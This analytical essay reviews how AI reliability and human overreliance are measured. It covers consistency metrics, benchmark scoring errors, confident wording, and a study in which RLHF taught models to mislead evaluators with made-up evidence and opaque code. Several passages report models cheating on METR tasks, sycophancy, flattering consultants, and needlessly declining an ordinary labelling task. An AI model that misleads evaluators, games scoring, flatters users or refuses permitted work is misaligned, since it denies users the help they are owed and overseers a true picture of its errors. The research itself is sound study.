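Language models can give different results when they repeat the same task, so two systems with 90% accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed. If a system has a 90% chance of success on each task and each run is independent, it passes eight runs in a row 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). If a system always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, it passes eight runs in a row on 90% of tasks.

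To distinguish systems that fail unpredictably from those that always fail the same tasks, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always fails the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1. This measure depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. Raising the success rate on every task from 90% to 99% would raise the score from 0.64 to 0.96.

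All the models tested had low consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. An overall index that averaged consistency, predictability (the Brier score) and robustness rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA.

Part of that flat trend comes from how Rabanser and colleagues built their index. Its robustness measure includes how well agents cope with failed tools and changed data formats, which most models already handled almost perfectly, leaving little room to improve. Models did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The researchers also left out safety violations, such as wrong charges or unauthorised changes, which had fallen markedly in recent models. They did so deliberately, because an average can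 hide a rare disaster. They used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and only 26 tasks from τ-bench. The finding that agents remain inconsistent is therefore better supported than the finding that reliability as a whole has barely improved.

Consistency makes a system easier to plan around, but it doesn't make errors easier to see. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who repeated the question would have known something was wrong. If the model had given the same wrong date each time, repetition would have made the error more believable. A more consistent model gives users fewer such warnings unless it is also right more often.

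A medical-education study by Zhang, Qu and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy* (which shares its main title with the signal-detection paper mentioned earlier), shows how far repeated runs can diverge. In May and June 2026, the researchers asked twelve models to label the 60 questions in an endocrinology exam, not answer them. Each question needed eight labels, such as its chapter, score and difficulty. Each model labelled the exam three times through its ordinary web interface.

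The study measured accuracy on completed work separately from the *task success rate*, which is the share of questions with all eight labels right, counting a failed run as zero. Across models, the median accuracy on completed work was 99.2%, and the median task success rate was 66.7%.

| Model | Accuracy on completed work | Task success rate | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
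| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.7% | Refused the file in one run |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33.3% | Declined the task in two runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.6% | 25.6% | Shortened one of the labels |

A single run would have given Gemini 3.5 Flash a score of either 0% or 100%, and neither describes a model that failed two runs out of three. Zhang and colleagues say that a single run would have ranked models like Gemini among the best, but this overstates the case, since a single run of Gemini would probably have failed. Three runs are also weak evidence, because a system that fails 30% of the time still passes three runs in a row about 34% of the time.

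Most of the failed runs were also obvious, because the user got a refusal or no output. Zhang and colleagues worried most about an error that barely affected the scores. The exam's author had given an introductory question the lowest of three levels of required mastery, and four models changed that level to the highest without flagging the change. One of them, DeepSeek-V4, did so in one of three runs and still had a task success rate of 99.4%. The finding rests on a single question, but it shows that a success rate can give more weight to obvious failures than to ones that are hard to notice.

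### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve relating the model's success to that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%.

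A 50% horizon of four hours doesn't mean that a user can hand over four-hour jobs, since the model fails half of them. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. How much shorter depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length / 50% horizon)

On a hypothetical curve with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour, the 90% horizon is about 27 minutes and the 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes. Real curves may be steeper or flatter. Estimates for very high success rates are also easily skewed because they depend on a handful of failures on short tasks, a few of which may be scoring errors.

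Neither horizon distinguishes a failed four-hour job that ends in an error message from one that ends in a finished-looking report with a wrong conclusion. The measure also assumes that the evaluator can tell success from failure, which isn't always so. METR (June 2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and in May it had called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

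The three figures differ only in how METR treated the cheating it had found. A run with undetected cheating would count as a success in all of them.

### Errors in the scoring itself

Every reliability measure depends on an answer key, a test or a grader, and these contain errors. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that errs 2% of the time scores about 93%, assuming its wrong answers don't match the wrong answers in the key. About five of its roughly seven recorded errors per 100 questions are right answers that the key marks wrong. As a model improves, errors in the key make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

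Such flaws are common. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions have problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a revision of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents were more accurate and better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when a faulty answer key marks it wrong.

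In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems in which a model's code has to pass a set of tests. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. It also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so a model might pass a faulty test by reproducing the expected solution from its training.

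Because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, its audit was well suited to finding tests that reject right answers. Tests that accept wrong answers would mostly appear among the problems models pass, which people have little reason to check. Any check that starts from failures has the same bias.

A strict comparison can also count formatting differences as errors. In the study of exam labels, the model Doubao scored 72.8% when the researchers compared its output with the key character by character and 99.4% when they ignored differences in spacing and punctuation.

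Errors the scorer accepts matter more for overreliance. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested AI graders that use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Each grader scored pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a hallucination. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with a general-purpose rubric.

| Type of hallucination | Correct answer scored higher | Tie | Hallucinated answer scored higher |
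|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.9% | 15.7% | 16.4% |
| Medium | 54.7% | 23.0% | 22.4% |

The grader failed to prefer the correct answer in about a third of the easy pairs and almost half of the medium ones. It was one fairly small model using one rubric, and a better grader might make fewer mistakes. But if a system's errors shifted from easy to medium, this grader would give it a higher score even though it made as many errors as before. A rising score is therefore weak evidence against the disguise view unless the scorer can detect errors that readers miss.

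### Measuring overreliance

To measure overreliance, researchers also have to find out what people do with the output. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several measures that predate chatbots.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the AI's | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Switch fraction | How often people drop their first answer for the AI's | Whether the switch was wise, unless split by whether the AI was right |
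| Weight of advice | (final − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) | Anything that isn't a number |
| Joint performance | Accuracy of person and AI together, compared with the person alone | Whether the person caught any errors |

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the AI's suggestion. If someone first guesses 100, the AI suggests 200 and the person settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. Joint performance, the accuracy of the person and the AI together, is the easiest measure to misread. A person who is right 70% of the time and accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time improves by 25 percentage points without catching any of the AI's errors. Some studies therefore report people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

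All of these measures are harder to apply to language models because conversations often have no clear moment when the user accepts an answer, replies can be partly right, and some questions have no agreed answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an early suggestion may influence everything the user does later.

The switch fraction and weight of advice also require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But chatbot users often ask because they have no answer yet, and having to produce one may make people in an experiment more critical than they would be at work.

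To measure reliance better, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking it from turn to turn and recording whether users open the sources a chatbot cites. They also recommend controlled studies with planted errors, so that researchers know which errors users could have caught.

One proposal for open-ended tasks is to judge reliance by outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the desired result. Fok and Weld's objection applies here, because good advice can turn out badly. The measure also works poorly for hidden errors. If a user submits a report with a wrong profit margin and never hears about it, they will say that they met their goal, and the case will count as appropriate reliance.

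Incident reports offer rough evidence from outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports using only their titles and descriptions. They counted a report as involving overreliance only if all three models agreed, which gave 147 reports, or 11%. To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 reports by hand without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with them on 78. Agreement beyond chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect).

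The sample for that check supposedly had 50 reports that the models had labelled as overreliance and 50 that they hadn't, but the results table gives the models' positive rate as 37% rather than 50%. If the table is correct, 11 of the 37 positive labels were wrong and the models missed 11 cases among the other 63. At the same rates, about 103 of the 147 positive labels in the whole database would be right and the models would have missed about 208 cases, so the true total would be near 310. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

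They also argue that errors become harder to detect as AI grows more capable, because its outputs look more convincing. The work they cite for this is from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether this has happened in the systems people use now.

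## Whether wrong answers have become more convincing

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 to see how errors change as models improve. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from an open research project. Some were *raw* models, which had only learned to predict text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. Nine of these *tuned* models had a raw counterpart of the same size, which helped to separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

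Every model attempted five types of task.

| Task | What the model has to do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | More letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within some distance of another | A less well-known city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings |
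| Transforms | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference schedule | Longer texts and bigger changes |

Zhou and colleagues scored each question's difficulty for people from 0 to 100, based on how often survey respondents expected an average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

The models received each question in 15 wordings that a real user might choose. A program then sorted about 4.2 million answers into right, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers include abstentions, such as refusals and "I don't know", as well as text that doesn't answer the question.

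### Errors on easy questions

Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so people didn't rely on them for addition. A few generations later, models could add 50-digit numbers, and people might reasonably start using them as calculators. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where such a model gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. The user had no reason to expect an error on such an easy sum, and may get the right answer by typing "3913 + 92 =" instead.

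*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a system fails more often on tasks that people find hard than on tasks they find easy. A model with perfect concordance would get everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. Users could learn that level and check only the answers to harder tasks.

Accuracy fell as questions got harder for humans, so human difficulty helped predict whether a model would answer correctly. But with few exceptions, none of the three model families was reliable even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones, and no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

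After the paper appeared, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models thought for between 50 and more than 140 seconds before giving a wrong answer. The researchers picked pairs of questions to show that the problem still existed, so these examples can't be used to estimate how common it was.

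More systematic work also found that models still failed easy problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known logic puzzles so that their solutions became trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. Models may also have more information about difficulty than they use. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that a simple statistical method could recover human ratings of problem difficulty from a model's internal activity, and that this signal grew stronger as training improved the model.

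### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

The finding that bears most directly on the disguise view concerns what models do when they can't answer. Raw models often produced text that wasn't an answer to anything. Tuned models did this much less, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. In the GPT family, avoidance shrank from the earliest models onwards, rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and had almost vanished by GPT-4. To track the change, Zhou and colleagues divided wrong answers by all failures:

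share of failures that are wrong answers = wrong ÷ (wrong + avoidant)

Among the raw models, this share rose with size. At any given size, tuning reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Avoidance also barely rose with difficulty, so models didn't decline the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

This is good evidence that failures became harder to see, since a wrong city name is a less obvious failure than irrelevant text. But much of what disappeared was babble that few people would want back. In tuned models, the remaining non-answers had shifted towards replies like "I don't know", which Zhou and colleagues count as a positive but inconsistent trend.

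The same exchange appears in some 2024 models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reprints their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (smallest) | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus (largest) | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
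| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |

Claude 3 Opus answered far more questions correctly than Haiku, and 39% of the answers it gave were right, against 21% for Haiku. It also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, because it attempted so many more questions. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini already attempted almost every question, so the larger GPT-4o had little room to attempt more, and it gave fewer wrong answers.

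eWeek's *AI's Errors Are Increasing Despite Advances in Reasoning* (2025) reported hallucination rates on SimpleQA of 51% for OpenAI's o3 and 79% for o4-mini, and said these were higher than the rates for OpenAI's earlier systems. If eWeek counted errors the same way as the source of the earlier models' figures, o3 did worse than o1-preview but better than GPT-4o, so the claim depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Later, gpt-5-thinking-mini reversed this apparent rise in errors by declining to answer about half the questions.

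o3 and o4-mini are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues excluded such models, so it matters whether reasoning changes the picture. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from, and found that reasoning training raised accuracy but made the models worse at declining questions that have no answer. Giving one of them more time to think improved its accuracy further and left its abstention no better, or worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved and still fail to say so. On a task that asks whether strings obey a made-up grammar, *RELIC* (2025) found that reasoning models gave up on sound methods as the problems got harder and fell back on shallow guesses.

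Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 15% of questions when it could think first and 7.7% when it couldn't. On the additional questions it declined, it usually began its reasoning by noting that it might need to look something up.

Models now differ so much in how often they abstain that it's hard to describe a single trend. In October 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with "I abstain from answering" as an option. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, two Gemini models on about 6%, three Claude models on 36% to 49%, and Astra on 63%. Sol and Astra are both OpenAI models, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict how often it abstains.

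Wilcox and colleagues then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. This made abstaining the only correct response, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Sol still chose a wrong option about nine times in ten or more. The small rise is less damning for a model that abstains often, because if it couldn't identify the right answer in the first place, it can't detect that the answer is missing.

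High abstention rates in tests like this one may also overstate how often models decline in ordinary use, where they aren't offered the option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave GPT-5.4-nano a set of logic problems, and it got 61.9% right. When the researchers added an "unknown" option, the model chose it on 69.4% of the problems that did have an answer. These figures add up to 131%, so the model must have switched from the right answer to "unknown" on at least 31% of the problems, though it may have guessed some of those answers the first time. Without such an option, models may hardly abstain at all. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) recorded a somewhat elevated abstention rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions of Islamic law, but it was still only 3.66%.

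### What people caught

A shift from non-answers to wrong answers matters less if people can spot the wrong answers. In a second survey (S2), Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with the models' outputs and asked them to mark each output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or say they were unsure. The researchers were most interested in wrong answers that people failed to spot.

Participants missed errors rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. A participant can redo a short sum, or compare the letters of "mummy" with those of "myyum" and find an *m* too many. Confirming the largest city within 98 km of Altea would take a map and a list of populations. This fits the visibility view that people catch errors when checking is easy, but few of the five tasks met that condition.

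Participants could tell which questions were difficult, and the models failed more on those, but participants still often accepted the wrong answers. According to Futurism, they misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time. Misjudging can also mean rejecting a right answer, so that range can't be read as how often they missed errors.

S2 has a more basic limit as a test of the disguise view. The article reports its results by question difficulty, not by model generation, so it shows that people miss many wrong answers but not that they miss more of GPT-4's than of GPT-3's. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* said that people using more advanced chatbots are "more likely to take their confident hallucinations at face value", which goes beyond what S2 measured. Engadget also quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the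 researchers, who described the finding more exactly. Models now answer almost everything, he said, "and that means more correct, but also more incorrect."

Most participants were also non-experts. IBM's *Large(r) language models* points out that people without deep expertise in a subject can't spot a model's errors as easily. S2 is a fair guide to how well non-experts catch errors, but a geographer or a chemist would presumably have caught more.

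Nobody appears to have published a repeat of S2 with models from 2025 or 2026. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is the nearest successor to the study as a whole. It rates test questions on the kinds of knowledge and thinking they require, then uses those ratings to predict whether a model will succeed. It could help people decide which tasks to give a model, but it doesn't test whether they notice the model's errors. Nobody seems to have shown people equal numbers of wrong answers from old and new models and compared how many they caught, which is necessary to test the disguise view.

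A small result from October 2026 suggests that any such comparison would depend on the task. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested three of the newest models on 50 very hard sudoku puzzles and 50 mazes. Most of their wrong sudoku grids broke a basic rule, such as repeating a digit in a row, which anyone could see by looking. In the mazes, the most common failure was a path that reached the exit but wasn't the shortest one, which happened 14 to 21 times per model. A person has to find a shorter path to notice that error.

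### Confident wording and polish

A wrong answer can also persuade through its wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how readily people rely on them. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models thousands of multiple-choice questions in five languages, and prompted the models to include a phrase such as "I think it's" or "I'm 100% sure". Human raters, or programs trained on their ratings, labelled the certainty of each phrase as weak, moderate or strong.

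In a separate experiment, bilingual speakers saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, then decided whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. In English, they relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

| Model (in English) | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded | Estimated overreliance |
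|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% | 25% |

GPT-4o, the more capable model, was wrong less often than the Llama models, and it was more accurate when it sounded sure. The Llama models' confident phrases were almost no guide to whether an answer was right. On this measure, GPT-4o's confidence was less misleading, which is the opposite of what one would expect if improvement mainly taught models to sound right.

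The estimate is rough because it assumes that people who rely on confident phrasing about hard geography would rely on it equally in other subjects, and that they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The models also rarely use such phrases unless prompted. Earlier work, which Rathi and colleagues cite, found that people rely even more on plain statements with no marker of confidence. Counting emphatic phrases may therefore miss most overreliance, since people also believe answers that don't sound emphatic.

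More hedging does not necessarily reduce overreliance. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, in line with how people speak the two languages. But bilingual participants discounted the Japanese hedges and relied on hedged answers more than they did in English. They also relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time, so estimated overreliance was about one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English.

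Stated confidence doesn't always improve with newer models either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Random matching would get a third right on average.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
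|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Lee, an independent researcher, chose three texts that run against stereotype and compared six models on them. OpenAI's newer model was far less overconfident than its older one, but DeepSeek V4, also a 2026 system, was as overconfident as GPT-4o. Five of the six models were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The study shows that overconfidence still occurs in current models, but not how common it is.

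Polish and citations may make wrong answers more convincing, as confident phrases do. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised chatbots in three rounds. Evaluators often conflated qualities they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues, and well-formed wrong answers passed as credible. Oliveira and colleagues describe a shift from plain factual errors to distortions of meaning that fluent prose and plausible citations conceal. This shift isn't evidence for the disguise view, that newer models hide their errors better, because the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the scoring sheets between rounds, and either change could have caused it.

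The claim is nevertheless common in the press. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that AI tools may be hallucinating less while stating their errors in confident language. None of the research it cites measures such a trend. In one study, medical students revised their notes with the help of AI drafts, which often left out important details. Another looked at why service workers neglected to check AI-written content. A third is closer to the question of persuasion, and found that when consultants tried to expose a model's mistakes, it responded with flattery and other persuasive techniques. This is a reason to doubt that arguing with a chatbot is a good way to check it, but Axios reports no comparison between older and newer models.

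### Whether failures follow a pattern

Users can guard against convincing errors if they know when to expect them, but this is harder if small changes in wording decide whether a model gets the answer right. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models gave much more stable results across the 15 wordings than raw ones did, though pockets of instability remained at all levels of difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones, so users couldn't find the best wording and stick to it.

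Newer models are more consistent, but they can still fail when an instruction changes slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on groups of ten slightly different versions of an instruction. GPT-5, the most reliable, scored 18.3% lower on this test than on the ordinary one. Part of the drop comes from the test's strictness, since a model must follow all ten versions to pass. A model with an independent 98% chance of following each version would follow all ten only 82% of the time.

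Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked more generally whether failures become less systematic as models improve. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is how much its answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and approaches 1 as its failures become random.

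Suppose two models each get a four-option question right 40% of the time. When the first model is wrong, it always picks the same option. The second picks each of the three wrong options equally often. Using squared error, one of the measures in the paper, both have a total error of 1.2. Variance makes up 0.48 of that for the first model and 0.72 for the second, so their error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 40% and 60%.

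Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this. When Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much less coherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions and tended to be less systematic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

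If this carries over to current systems, they will fail on long and difficult tasks in ways that past failures don't predict, so users can't learn a list of things to avoid. That remains a guess, because the study used models from 2025 and tasks with clear right answers.

Scattered errors show up when the user asks again, as DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays did. In the two-model example, suppose the user asks twice and accepts an answer only if both replies agree. The first model will give the same wrong answer twice 36% of the time, and the second only 12%. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged repeated answers from o4-mini. The variance shrank in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias did not change. Repetition is much less practical when an agent acts in the world, because it usually can't undo sending an email or deleting a file and try again.

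Agreement between repeated attempts can also mislead. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents based on four models repeatedly on 200 questions. On the 36 hardest questions, agents behaved consistently in 61 cases and were consistently wrong in 52 of them. That figure is high partly because the researchers defined hard questions as those the models got wrong more than 60% of the time. When they scored answers more leniently, consistency was a good sign even on the hard questions. But users don't know in advance which questions are in the hard group.

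## Whether training on human approval hides errors

It is hard to tell whether training changed how errors look by comparing wrong answers from different model generations, because the models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test is to train one model on human approval and compare its errors before and after.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They first distinguish three quantities that people often conflate when discussing RLHF.

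| Quantity | What sets it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | Experts without time limits, or a full set of tests | Usually too expensive to use on a large scale |
| Human ratings | People with limited time | Teach the reward model what people approve of |
| Reward model's score | An automatic prediction of the human rating | The language model learns to raise it |

Training directly raises only the score. The developer hopes that ratings will rise with the score, and correctness with the ratings.

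Training on human approval can raise a model's score without making its answers more accurate. In a made-up example, half of a model's answers are right, and 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones quote a source. Raters who have no time to check the source prefer answers with quotations, and the reward model learns this preference. A reader who accepts only answers with quotations at first accepts 60% of all answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones. Training then leads the model to put a quotation, real or invented, in every answer. The score rises, but the same reader now accepts every answer and catches no errors, although half of the answers are still wrong.

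The score can also rise without people being fooled. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising system trained on an automatic measure of summary quality, which learned to write barely readable summaries that any reader would reject. Errors become harder to see only if people miss the same flaws that the reward model misses.

Training on human approval hides some errors. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators in preference data from the AI company Anthropic tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Training against a model of such preferences sometimes made replies less truthful in order to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

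Raters also reward tidiness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a large raw Llama model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes off topic and mentions the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training would reply quite differently, and the book's most compelling account of RLHF is that it changes style. A cleaner style makes correct answers easier to use, but it also removes messiness that could have warned readers of an error.

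### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. A model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words).

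In the second task, a model wrote programs for APPS, a benchmark of difficult coding problems. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

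The researchers trained the story model separately with two reward models. The *task-specific* one had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. The *general* one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

For programming there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers made a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The substitute therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its rewards correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as those judgements did with each other (0.63).

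The table below shows the results. Wen and colleagues say that correctness barely increased. However, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that restates the results for the general reward model, reports a 1.8-point fall.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | −1.8 points | Little or none |
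| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Misses among wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The story evaluators were initially wrong 41% to 43% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

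The evaluators could have become more lenient, which would have raised both approvals and misses. The figures allow a rough check, because each extra miss adds one approval and one error, while each extra rejection of a correct output adds an error and removes an approval. If correctness stayed level, task-specific training led to about 11 more misses and about 5 more false rejections per 100 outputs, so evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. In programming, nearly all the extra errors were misses. The general reward led to about 9 more misses and 2 fewer false rejections, so leniency may explain part of that result.

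Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause either. Story evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two story settings, and for nine of the ten programmers. With only ten people, the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

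A control run supports attributing the effect to the reward. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of human approval, correctness rose and misses increased far less. On the story task, the reward no longer depended on how well the model argued, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, the story model's errors were often easy to spot. An argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting B, or include made-up evidence that had nothing to do with the answer. After training, the model still made up evidence, but evaluators found it more convincing. One evaluator cited made-up statistics as a reason to agree with an argument. The trained model's arguments also supported the same answer throughout, used the parts of the passage that favoured that answer, and contained subtler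 mistakes about cause and effect.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separately named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up trying to follow them and relied on tests. Many evaluators also looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of that code.

In one example, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the one it wrote after training passed only 26.8%. The evaluator easily found the fault in the first program because its structure was clear. The second program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

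Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal activity to find the faulty programs automatically. It did little better than chance, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified faults that researchers had deliberately trained another model to produce.

### What the models couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code from this work because they wanted to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR blog track, they report that their story models chose the same letter about 98% of the time after training. The letter was A in some runs and B in others. The original model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time before approval training began.

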